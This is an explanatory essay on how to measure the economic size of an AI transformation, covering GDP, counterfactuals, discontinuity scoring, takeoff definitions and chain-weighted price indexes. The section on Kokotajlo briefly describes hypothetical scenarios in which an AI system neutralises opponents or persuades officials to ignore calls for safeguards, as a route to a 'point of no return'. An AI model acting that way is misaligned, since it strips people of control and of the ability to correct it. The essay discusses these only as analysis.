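# Measuring the size of an AI-driven economic transformation, whether or not it is sudden

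## The question and the economic terms it needs

Economists judge the effect of a technology by comparing what an economy produces with what it would have produced without that technology. They have done this for steam engines, railways and computers, and since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 many have tried it for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly by forecasting future effects rather than measuring past ones. Claims that AI will transform the economy usually combine two assertions: that output will become much larger, and that the change will come suddenly or will feed on itself and keep speeding up. Neither assertion implies the other, although people tend to argue about them as if they were one claim. It therefore makes sense to ask how to measure the size of the change without settling whether it will be sudden or self-reinforcing.

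### The spread of forecasts

In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) found that forecasts published since ChatGPT's release have AI adding between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. The table shows what each end of that range would mean after ten years if the economy would otherwise grow at 2 percent a year. The chart published with Shenk's article in the magazine AI Frontiers uses the same baseline.

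| AI's addition to annual growth | Total growth per year | Output after ten years (today = 100) | Output relative to the path without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 122 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 points | 2.1% | 123 | 1.01 |
| 30 points | 32% | 1,606 | 13.2 |

At the low end, ten years of AI are worth about six months of ordinary growth. At the high end, output is thirteen times what it would have been. (Shenk puts the gap in 2035 near a quadrillion dollars. Ten years at 32 percent would take US output from about $31 trillion to about $500 trillion a year, so that figure looks roughly twice too high, though the gap is absurdly wide either way.)

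Both ends of the range can mislead. The high end comes from *GATE* (2025), a simulation that Ege Erdil and colleagues built at Epoch AI, a research organisation. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which puts fourteen forecasts into one table, lists GATE at 30 extra percentage points of growth a year. But his own summary describes 30 percent as the growth rate of world output that the model reaches by 2035, a much weaker claim than 30 extra points in every one of ten years. Erdil has also written that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next decade. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) calls the model's default figure of 23 percent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely" and recommends the model only for qualitative insight. Potlogea helped to build the model. The table's highest figure therefore marks the edge of the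 range more than it represents a forecast that anyone involved holds.

At the low end, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimates in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over the ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. The bread economy below shows why the matching gain in output is larger.

Cunningham's table has no forecasts between 3 and 18 points a year. Twelve of the fourteen are below 3, and the other two are 18 and 30.

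### Why the argument turns to a singularity

That empty stretch partly explains why disputes about numbers so often become disputes about whether a "singularity" is coming. In mathematics a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, but in economics people use the word more loosely, for growth that keeps accelerating. In Shenk's illustration, growth is 2 percent in the first year, 8 percent in the fifth and 25 percent in the tenth, because AI systems take over research and the research produces better AI systems. Such forecasts typically assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, think forecasts differ mostly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. If so, accepting a high number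 also means accepting a story about self-improving machines, and anyone who finds that story silly will reject the number too.

The two sides of the debate then stop engaging with each other. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President, tabulates estimates for limited AI and places AGI outside its scope. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, does put moderate and extreme scenarios on one chart. Their central case has US output per person growing at 2.1 percent a year for ten years, which they call "not trivial but not earth shattering either". The chart also shows a singularity and human extinction. The journalist John Thornhill, writing about the chart in *Who's right about AI*, opened with the extinction scenario.

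An answer about the singularity, or even about AGI, would probably not settle the size, because two people could agree entirely about future AI and still differ greatly about output. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public what they expected. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year. When asked to suppose rapid progress, with AI surpassing humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts raised their forecast only to around 4 percent. Most of the disagreement among experts was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. This fits poorly with O'Neill and colleagues' explanation but does not refute it, since that explanation concerns the gap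 between clusters and the people surveyed mostly gave answers near the low cluster.

Conversely, one can know the size of a transformation without knowing how it happens. On Shenk's accelerating path, with the missing years filled in by straight lines, output after ten years is 2.9 times its starting level. Steady growth of 11.35 percent a year, with no acceleration after the first year, leads to the same level. Someone deciding how many power stations the country needs in year ten has to know that multiple, and knowing the shape of the path is no substitute. The shape does matter for the years before and after, and for how much warning there is.

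Budget offices already have to estimate how much AI will add to growth. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares projections for the US Congress, assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth between 2026 and 2036. Fortune (2026) reports that CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI. CBO expects the economy to grow 1.8 percent a year overall, while the administration expects 3.0 percent. AI explains only part of that difference (immigration is another), and neither forecast assumes a singularity. Yet after ten years of compounding, the administration's forecast implies an economy 12 percent larger than CBO's, and tax receipts and debt ratios depend on which forecast is closer. According to Shenk, a government could err by borrowing against a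 windfall that never comes, or by keeping an unemployment system built for small changes and then facing a large one.

### Output, growth and doubling time

A toy economy, an island that makes only bread, is enough to define the terms. The island has 100 bakers and 100 ovens. It bakes 100,000 loaves a year, which sell for $2 each.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year, here $200,000. "Final" means that GDP counts the loaves but not the flour, because the price of a loaf already covers the flour. Suppose that next year the island bakes 102,000 loaves and the price rises to $2.10. GDP is then $214,200, an increase of 7.1 percent, but most of that increase comes from the higher price. CBO defines real GDP as GDP "adjusted to remove the effects of changes in prices". At the old price, the new output is worth $204,000, so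 real GDP has grown by 2 percent. This correction is trivial for one unchanging product but becomes harder when an economy makes many products and they change.

The level of output is the amount produced in a given year, and the growth rate is the proportional increase from one year to the next. Suppose a better yeast raises the island's output by 10 percent, once, after which growth continues at 2 percent as before. Economists call this a level effect. If instead the bakers take up systematic experimenting and growth rises permanently from 2 to 3 percent, that is a growth effect. A statement of size has to specify a date, because the two effects can be almost equal at one date and very different at another. After ten years, output is 10 percent above the old path in the first case and 10.2 percent above it in the second. After fifty years, it is still 10 percent above in the first case but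 63 percent above in the second.

The White House chapter includes two figures of 45 percent that are easy to confuse, because one is a change in the level of GDP and the other is an annual growth rate. One study it lists estimates that AI would raise the level of US GDP by 20 to 45 percent after ten years. In a paper by the economist Robin Hanson on machines that can do every human task, the economy grows by 45 percent each year. The top of the first estimate amounts to just under 4 extra percentage points of growth a year, while growth of 45 percent a year for ten years would multiply output by 41.

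The 41 comes from compounding: each year's growth applies to everything that earlier years added. At low rates one hardly notices. Ten years at 2 percent give 21.9 percent, against the 20 percent of simple addition. Ten years at 32 percent give an increase of about 1,500 percent, against 320. A convenient way to feel the difference is the doubling time, the time output takes to double at a given rate. If output grows continuously at rate *g*, then after *t* years it has multiplied by *e*^(*gt*). Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

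doubling time = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.693 / *g*

The continuous rate *g* is slightly lower than the yearly percentage *r* that newspapers print; the conversion is *g* = ln(1 + *r*). For the island at 2 percent, *g* is 0.0198 and output doubles in 35 years. With the smallest AI effect in the table it doubles in a little over 33 years, and with the largest in two and a half. (Skip the conversion and the last figure comes out at 2.2 years, which is why it matters at high rates and hardly at all at low ones.)

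### What produces the output

The island's ovens are its capital: things that people have made and that help to make other things. The bakers' work is its labour. A production function is a rule that gives the output for any amounts of capital and labour. A common form, with numbers that fit the island, is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

where *Y* is loaves a year, *K* is ovens, *L* is bakers and *A* is 1,000. The exponents correspond to the shares of income that go to capital and to labour. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put labour's share at 60 percent today.

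Doubling the ovens without adding bakers raises output to only about 132,000 loaves, because each baker has two ovens but still one pair of hands. Doubling both ovens and bakers doubles output. A better way of baking raises *A*, so the same bakers and ovens produce more bread.

*A* is total factor productivity (TFP), which nobody observes directly. Statisticians measure output, capital and labour, and calculate TFP growth as the part of output growth that capital and labour do not account for. If the island's output grows by 2 percent in a year when ovens increase by 2 percent and bakers by 0.5 percent, then capital accounts for 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points and labour for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points, leaving 0.9 for TFP. That 0.9 includes the effect of better recipes and any error in counting the loaves.

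This also explains the difference between Acemoglu's two figures. When *A* rises, ovens become more profitable and the islanders build more of them, so output rises by more than TFP. In this production function, the long-run output gain is the TFP gain divided by 0.6. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent gain in TFP becomes a 1.1 percent gain in output, which is the bottom of the 1.1 to 1.6 percent range that MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives for GDP in the same paper. Comparing one economist's TFP figure with another's GDP figure exaggerates their disagreement, but not by nearly enough to explain a range from 0.1 to 30.

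AI could act like a better recipe, which raises *A*, or like more equipment, which raises *K*. The high forecasts depend instead on machines doing the baker's own work. The islanders could then build bakers the way they build ovens, and a shortage of workers would no longer limit output to 132,000 loaves. The formula above would no longer describe the island, and much of the argument among modellers is about what should replace it.

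### The counterfactual

The last term is the counterfactual, the estimated course of the economy without the technology. The size of a transformation is output at some date divided by counterfactual output at the same date. In three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than in an economy without AI.

The counterfactual in that ratio cannot be observed. Suppose the island buys a new kind of oven, and its output then grows by 3 percent a year, reaching 134,400 loaves after ten years. If output would have grown by 2 percent a year without the oven, the counterfactual is 121,900 loaves and the size of the change is 1.10. If the island's bakers were growing old and output would have grown by only 1 percent a year, the counterfactual is 110,500 loaves, and the same observed output gives a size of 1.22.

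Anyone who looks back on AI from 2036 will face the same difficulty. US growth has averaged about 3 percent since 1947, according to MIT. Karger and colleagues put the typical official baseline at 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. If the US grows by 3 percent a year until 2036, AI will appear to have had no effect relative to the post-war average, but to have made the economy 10 percent larger relative to the medium-run baseline. CBO's projection of 1.8 percent would also need adjusting before it could serve as the counterfactual, because it already includes AI's contribution.

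The choice of baseline affects forecasts less than measurements. A forecast that AI will add 30 percentage points to annual growth gives a ratio of 13.2 on a baseline of 2 percent and 12.9 on a baseline of 3 percent. A measurement starts from total growth, so the baseline determines how much of that total is attributed to AI.

### Three kinds of evidence

Historical measurement is the only one of the three methods that studies transformations that have already happened. Researchers reconstruct output from old records and compare it with an estimate of what output would have been without the steam engine or the railway. Applying the result to AI requires assuming that AI resembles the earlier technology in the respects that matter, and the people who expect the most from AI reject that assumption.

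A researcher using a growth model instead writes down a production function, lets AI change part of it, and works out the path of output that follows. The reasoning is explicit, so critics can identify the assumption that drives the result. But the results can only be as good as the equations, and small changes in how the inputs combine can make a large difference. Researchers often use history and models together. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, drew on both to ask whether world output might one day grow by more than 30 percent a year.

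Engineering-style accounts begin with physical production. On the island, one would ask how many loaves' worth of effort it takes to build an oven, how long that takes, and how soon a fully automatic bakery could build another. *GATE* partly borrows from this approach to trace how spending on chips and research becomes computing power and how computing power becomes automated tasks, then uses a fairly standard growth model. Such an account can put a ceiling on how fast output could grow, but it doesn't show whether anyone would want to build that many bakeries or be allowed to.

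## Size, speed, acceleration and discontinuity

Output that grows by 2 percent a year takes about 116 years to rise tenfold. At 10 percent a year it takes 24 years, and at 30 percent a little under 9. The size of a transformation is output divided by what output would have been otherwise, so the same tenfold rise can correspond to different sizes. If output would have grown by 2 percent a year anyway, the size is 6.2 for growth of 10 percent and 8.4 for growth of 30 percent. For growth of 2 percent it is 1, which means that output is no higher than it would have been.

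### Four quantities

Write *Y*(*t*) for output in year *t* and *C*(*t*) for counterfactual output in the same year.

- Size is *Y*(*t*) / *C*(*t*).
- Speed is the growth rate, *Y*(*t*) / *Y*(*t* − 1) − 1.
- Acceleration is a rise in that growth rate from one year to the next.
- A discontinuity is a single jump well above the earlier trend. The usual unit is years: how much sooner output reached its new level than the trend would have taken it there.

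Measuring speed and acceleration requires only a record of actual output. Identifying a discontinuity also requires a judgement about the earlier trend, and measuring size requires an estimate of what output would have been without AI over the whole period.

Suppose three economies would each have grown by 2 percent a year without AI. In the first, AI raises output by 28 percent in the first year and then adds nothing more. In the second, growth rises to 3 percent at the start and stays there. In the third, growth rises evenly from 2 percent in the first year to 4 percent in the twenty-fifth, and keeps rising at the same pace.

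| Path | Size after 25 years | Size after 50 years | Growth in year 25 | Still accelerating in year 25? | Largest discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 28% | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2% | No | 12 years |
| 3% from the start | 1.28 | 1.63 | 3% | No | Half a year |
| Growth rising evenly | 1.28 | 2.7 | 4% | Yes | Almost none |

The size after twenty-five years is not enough to tell these economies apart, and knowing that there was a discontinuity reveals very little about the size. If output jumps by 10 percent in one year, on top of ordinary growth of 2 percent, it reaches a level that it would otherwise have reached about five years later (ln 1.1 / ln 1.02 = 4.8). Everyone would notice such a jump, but the size would be only 1.10 at every later date.

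Acceleration can be just as misleading. If growth triples from 0.1 to 0.3 percent a year, output after fifty years is only about 10 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate.

### Scoring a jump in years

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in order to judge how likely one is in AI. The companion page, *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, explains the scoring with an example. In the example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new invention then reaches 800 units. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that have passed gives a score of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it scores at least ten years and "large" if it scores at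 least 100.

In an economy growing at 2 percent a year, the ten-year threshold corresponds to a 22 percent jump in output, and the hundred-year threshold to output more than seven times as high. But the number of years depends on the earlier growth rate as well as the size of the jump. A 10 percent jump counts as five years in that economy and 95 years in one that had been growing by 0.1 percent a year, although its size is 1.10 in both.

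The researchers also have to decide what the trend was. They choose the period that counts as the recent past, treat the trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and take the average rate between the first and last points of the period. These choices can greatly change the result. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous iron steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years early on an exponential trend in ship size. The group had no long record for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. On a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises as ships get bigger, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. The warships' tonnage shows eleven jumps of more than ten years on the usual trends and none on a hyperbolic one.

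World output has the same ambiguity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that a hyperbolic curve fits the last 10,000 years of world GDP, so one could call the Industrial Revolution continuous, or equally say it "exploded out of nowhere" on a scale of millennia.

The spacing of the records also affects the score. If the only surviving output figures for the economy in the table that grew steadily by 3 percent a year were twenty-five years apart, it would score 12 years, the same as the economy that jumped by 28 percent in a single year. AI Impacts' own series for book production has one point every fifty or hundred years and shows four jumps of more than a century. Points that far apart cannot show whether the increase was sudden. Scoring old GDP estimates this way raises the same problem.

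The group found 88 substantial discontinuities in 38 trends, but a researcher judged only 20 to be "robust", meaning a clear break from a well-established trend. The group also chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the counts give at best a loose upper limit for technology in general.

A large jump in a technical measure also implies little about the economy. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost of a given explosion. Telecommunications went from telegraph wires to optical fibre between 1840 and 2015 without any jump of more than ten years in the group's measure, bandwidth multiplied by distance.

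### What the definitions in use combine

Most of the best-known definitions of an AI-driven transformation mix two or more of size, speed, acceleration and discontinuity, and none gives an explicit size.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky described it as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This is mainly a claim about size, though it probably also implies a lasting acceleration, since growth stayed higher after the Industrial Revolution. The definition specifies no date or unit, and a comparison with Britain's output in 1830 would set a far lower threshold than a comparison with world output today. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*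 (2019) calls it "far from obvious" what it would mean for advances in AI to cause such a change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser concedes that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, and suspects that loose talk of a "4th industrial revolution" is partly responsible.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks of transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy". This means a tenfold rise in the growth rate, not necessarily in output. If the world economy would otherwise grow at 3 percent, growth would have to reach 30 percent, but the definition sets no duration. The size of the transformation, measured as output relative to what it would have been at 3 percent, would be 1.26 after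 one year and 10.3 after ten. Cotra also assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. Software could therefore meet her definition even if actual growth stayed at 3 percent because companies were slow to adopt it or governments forbade it.

"Explosive growth" usually means world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. Davidson uses that threshold, and so do Potlogea and Ho when they describe the optimists' side of the debate. It measures only speed, so growth that stayed at 31 percent for a century would meet it without accelerating. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use a stricter version, in which output must exceed 130 percent of its previous maximum. Their version doesn't count recovery from a disaster as explosive growth. If output falls from 100 to 75 and returns to 100 the next year, it has grown by 33 percent but is no higher than before the fall.

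Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined "slow takeoff" to mean that the world economy doubles over some full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His definition, which AI Impacts reproduces, also requires a doubling in eight years before a doubling in two. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 percent a year and a one-year doubling means 100 percent, so the test limits how abruptly growth may accelerate from 19 percent to 100 percent, but it does not specify how growth gets from 3 percent to 19 percent.

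"Slow" is an odd word for this, because output has at least quadrupled by the end of both doublings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years, so the same takeoff can be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and AI output triples every year. While AI produces about 1 percent as much as humans do, hardly anyone looking at GDP would notice. If human output stays flat, total output then grows by 2, 7, 20, 50 and 100 percent in successive years. It nearly doubles over the first four of those years, and even slight growth in human output would complete the doubling. This is therefore a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, although annual growth rises from 2 percent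 to 100 percent in four years.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes both size and speed in its definition of a transformation, which must be "at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution" but take vastly less time. An AI transformation as large as the Industrial Revolution that took equally long would not qualify. The lab starts from the economist William Nordhaus's idea of an economic singularity, which is about acceleration, and assesses each indicator by how far it points towards explosive growth. In July 2026, the lab reported that it saw no decisive evidence of transformation, which is compatible with AI having already raised output by a percent or two.

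### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Besides criticising one definition, Kokotajlo thinks that GDP is a poor guide to AI timelines (forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive) and to the speed of takeoff. Whether this is a reason not to measure an AI transformation by output depends on which of his premises one considers.

He begins with the purpose of a forecast. He thinks the event that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could come on the day a dangerous system finishes training, or earlier. A reader can fully accept this view of which event matters and still want to know how much larger the economy will be.

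His second premise is that AI capabilities would cause faster growth only after a lag. Companies have to design products and robots, test them, build factories, and compete with incumbents that have already paid their fixed costs. This premise does affect the measurement of size, because the measured effect on output in the early years will be smaller than the same technology's eventual effect. An early figure may be correct for its date but of little use for predicting later ones.

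In support, Kokotajlo asks what else could speed up the world economy in the next twenty years, and finds space mining, fusion power and 3D printing unlikely candidates. If he is right, we could attribute a very large change, such as world growth reaching 30 percent, to AI without carefully estimating what growth would have been otherwise. The argument helps much less if growth rises from 2 to 3 percent, because that could have many causes.

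The third premise is that the point of no return would also follow from AI capabilities, but possibly from different ones and after a different delay. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be worth the price as the power behind a political faction. It might need even less influence than that if it only had to persuade officials to ignore people calling for more safeguards. Kokotajlo argues that unless someone can show that both the capabilities and the delays match, there is no reason to expect faster growth and the point of no return to arrive together. The logic seems right to me, but the argument concerns timing and power. A faction that seizes control without producing anything changes who decides what happens to output, which GDP does not measure.

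Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquests. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying on the analogy. The analogy also compares the power of a few countries with the output of the whole world, and a world total can hide faster growth in the places where a change begins.

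One of his scenarios does bear on how to measure size. Rival superpowers might keep most of their best AI research off the market, so that output barely changes even though the technology could raise it a great deal. The transformation would then be small in actual size but large in potential. Cotra's condition about profitable use means that her definition covers potential size, whereas national accounts record actual output.

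For takeoff speed, Kokotajlo would replace GDP with a description of the period before the point of no return. He would call a takeoff slower the more that smaller failures give warning, AI systems differ from one another, people worry about the risks, many projects share the lead, and the world is already visibly strange. He offers two scenarios in which this description and Christiano's test disagree:

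- Deployment takes years, so everyone sees powerful AI coming, but growth then goes from 3 percent to 300 percent without stopping at 30. The takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's description and fast by Christiano's test.
- A government builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system quickly neutralises its opponents, but its cost holds back the economy, and output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. Now the takeoff is fast by Kokotajlo's description and slow by Christiano's test.

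Both scenarios weaken GDP as a measure of warning time, but neither makes it especially hard to divide output at a given date by its counterfactual.

Kokotajlo responds to the objection that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure by saying that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one. But for someone who wants to know about output, output is the right thing to measure. Another objector proposes using the market value of AI companies instead, and Kokotajlo agrees that it would be a significantly better proxy. It may well be better for timing, since investors look ahead. But it would be a bad measure of size, because a company's share price reflects the profits it is expected to keep, and most of the gain in output could go to its customers.

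The strongest objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require automating, say, 30 percent of human tasks, and that these could already include enough tasks for a point of no return. He has no estimate behind the 30 percent, which is an illustration, so his reply shows that the point of no return could come first but not that this is likely. Christiano expects growth to come first because he thinks any powerful system will be preceded by a cruder version that is already worth a lot.

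*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* also argues that governments may keep AI out of housing and medicine, leaving the world with very strong AI tools and little extra growth. That is a good reason not to infer capability from GDP. But if rules hold output down, the economic transformation is smaller, and a measure that shows a small one is correct. A commenter on the post asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. Statistics that cover the whole economy probably would not have.

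A later report from Open Philanthropy avoids the problem by measuring takeoff in capabilities. Its measure is the time AI will take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. This addresses Kokotajlo's concern better than GDP does, but converting it into an amount of output would require a model of how the economy responds.

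### What a statement of size has to specify

"AI will make the economy ten times larger" leaves out four things.

The measured size of a transformation depends first on which quantity is used. Real GDP, GDP per person and total factor productivity (TFP) can change by different amounts. If real GDP rises tenfold because the population does, GDP per person stays the same and people are no better off on average.

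The size of a gain depends on the place being measured, because a large gain in one country can be modest for the world. If AI raises output by 20 percent in a country that accounts for a quarter of the world economy, and has no effect elsewhere, world output rises by 5 percent.

The period needs a starting date and an end date, since a lasting change in growth has a different size every year.

Finally, "without AI" can describe several counterfactuals. It might mean a world in which nobody ever developed machine learning, or one in which AI stopped improving in 2025 but people kept using what they had. In either case, engineers and investors would have turned to other projects. A counterfactual that removes the data centres but leaves out what people would have built instead will overstate AI's importance.

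An example of a complete statement is that real GDP in the United States in 2036 is 12 percent higher than it would have been if AI had stayed as it was at the end of 2025. This claim could be badly wrong, and what GDP would have been without further change in AI will always be an estimate, but people who disagree about the claim are disagreeing about the same number.

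## Measuring output when prices and products change

A claim about US real GDP in 2036 is harder to check than one about the bread island, because by then prices will have changed by different amounts and some of the products sold don't exist yet. Statisticians have sensible ways of handling this, but the GDP figure they get depends on which one they choose. The choice matters most when one part of the economy improves much faster than the rest, as many people expect to happen with AI.

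### Apples and brass

*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of an economy with two goods. In the starting year, people buy three units each of apples and brass, at $1 a unit. Then someone discovers a far better way to make brass. The price of brass falls to 10 cents a unit and people buy 15 units, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same.

Total spending falls from $6 to $4.50, so at current prices the economy has shrunk by a quarter, although people have as many apples as before and five times as much brass. Real GDP is meant to correct this, traditionally by valuing both years' output at one fixed set of prices. At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises 36 percent, from $3.30 to $4.50. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because brass makes up half of the starting year's output at the old prices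 and 9 percent of it at the new ones.

Valuing output at old prices usually gives a higher growth figure than valuing it at recent ones. People buy more of whatever becomes cheaper, so old prices overvalue the goods whose output grows fastest. Economists call this substitution bias. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US economic growth in 1998 using four base years. Growth was 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. Computers account for much of the difference.

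Until 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles US GDP, used fixed prices and moved the base year forward every five years, which meant revising past growth each time. Since then it has used chain-weighting. For apples and brass the steps are:

1. Value both years' quantities at last year's prices and take the ratio, which is 3.
2. Do the same at this year's prices, which gives 1.36.
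3. Multiply the two ratios and take the square root, which gives 2.02. Output has grown by 102 percent.
4. Repeat this for the next pair of years, with that pair's prices, and multiply the results together.

With *p* for prices, *q* for quantities and sums over all goods, the growth factor from year 0 to year 1 is

√[ (Σ*p*₀*q*₁ / Σ*p*₀*q*₀) × (Σ*p*₁*q*₁ / Σ*p*₁*q*₀) ]

When year-to-year changes are modest, real GDP growth is very close to the average growth rate of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. Most of the odd behaviour of real GDP follows from this weighting.

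Suppose that every year for ten years, the price of brass falls tenfold and the quantity rises fivefold, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

| After | At the starting prices | Chain-weighted | At the final year's prices | Chain-weighted growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 2.02 | 1.36 | 102% |
| 2 years | 13 | 3.37 | 1.24 | 67% |
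| 5 years | 1,563 | 6.56 | 1.03 | 13% |
| 10 years | 4.9 million | 7.44 | 1.001 | 0.4% |

Brass production grows at a constant rate, but chain-weighted output growth slows because brass's share of total spending falls from half to 0.1 percent.

Transistors are the extreme real-world case. One cost something like $1,000 in 1949, and factories now make nearly a sextillion (10²¹) a year. At the 1949 price, a year's output would be worth about 10²⁴ dollars, roughly 30 billion times US GDP. But nobody would have bought that many at $1,000 each. As Whelan says of computers, the quantities would never have grown so much if prices had not fallen, so valuing the new quantities at the old prices describes an economy that could not have existed.

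Chain-weighting also has a drawback, because the parts no longer add up to the whole. Between 1996 and 1998 US real GDP grew by 3.8 percent a year. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP leaves a remainder that grew by 2.1 percent a year, which could suggest that computers were responsible for almost half of all growth. Whelan shows that this subtraction understates growth in the rest of the economy. The correct method is to rebuild the index without computers, or to calculate their contribution using their share of spending. Subtracting "real AI output" from real GDP to find AI's contribution would repeat the error. The fixed-price series would have been misleading in a different way, since its growth rises sharply after 1995 and reaches 6.6 percent by 1998 in the San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*.

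### The price of light

Chain-weighting determines how much weight each good gets, but it doesn't correct errors in the price indexes for those goods. In 1997 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) acknowledged that its new method did not correct whatever bias there was in the detailed price indexes used for about three quarters of consumer spending.

The classic study of such a bias is Nordhaus's *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). It examines lighting because the service lighting provides, illumination, has stayed the same for thousands of years. A lumen-hour (the light from a source of one lumen, burning for an hour) is as useful from an oil lamp as from a fluorescent tube. Nordhaus could therefore estimate the price of light itself back to Babylonian times. Our World in Data's *The productivity of labor in producing light* (2018) republishes his series on how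 many lumen-hours an hour of labour yielded between 1800 and 1992.

He found that conventional price indexes understate the growth of lighting output since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. An error that large can build up from ordinary statistical practice. Suppose a dollar buys 1,000 lumen-hours from candles, and then electric light arrives and gives 10,000 for the same dollar. A statistician who follows the price of candles until people stop buying them, and the price of electricity from then on, will record two flat prices. Light has become ten times cheaper, but neither price shows this because the fall happened when people switched products.

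Spread over the 192 years of the series, the error is between 3.6 and 3.9 percent a year. Its effect on total output is much smaller. If lighting took a steady 1 percent of spending, correcting the error would add less than 0.04 percentage points to annual growth and make the economy 7 or 8 percent larger at the end of the period. Nordhaus suggests that real output and wages may have grown significantly faster since the Industrial Revolution than the records show, which would require similar errors for many other products. Such errors are plausible for medicine or long-distance communication, but much less so for bread. Nordhaus picked light because it can be counted, but few other products deliver one countable thing, so errors in measuring them are hard to check.

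### How a new good can slow growth

Even if every price index were perfect, real GDP could behave strangely once a technology made new kinds of product possible. The economist Philip Trammell shows this with an example that has two unnamed goods. It is easier to follow if they are bread and space travel. The population is fixed, people consume everything they produce, and each person's well-being is

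*u* = ln(bread) + travel

Each extra unit of travel adds 1 to well-being. Extra bread adds less the more bread a person already has, and when a person has exactly one unit, a little more bread is worth as much as the same amount of travel.

At first the economy produces only bread, and both production and GDP grow by 2 percent a year. In year 0, when bread has reached one unit per person, a technical advance makes it possible to automate everything the economy would ever have made without it. The same advance makes space travel possible at the same price as bread. Nobody buys any yet, because at that point a unit of travel is worth exactly what it costs in bread.

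For the next 14 years, machines get better at producing both goods at a rate of 30 percent a year. People now value extra travel more than extra bread, so all the extra capacity goes into travel. After 14 years the economy can produce *e*^(0.3 × 14), or about 67, units in all, and people choose 1 of bread and 66 of travel. GDP has grown at a rate of 30 percent a year.

From year 14 on, productivity in bread grows by 100 percent a year and productivity in travel stops growing. Each time bread halves in price, people buy twice as much of it, and at that point a little more bread is again worth just what it costs. Their spending on bread therefore never changes. It remains 1/67 of the total, and GDP growth is

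(1/67) × 100% + (66/67) × 0% ≈ 1.5% a year

If nobody had invented space travel, GDP would have grown by 30 percent a year and then by 100 percent a year indefinitely. Yet people are better off with travel at every date after year 0. The formula for well-being also implies that once bread grows at 100 percent a year, it adds one unit to each person's well-being every year, whether or not travel exists. GDP growth records this same yearly improvement as 100 percent without travel and 1.5 percent with it.

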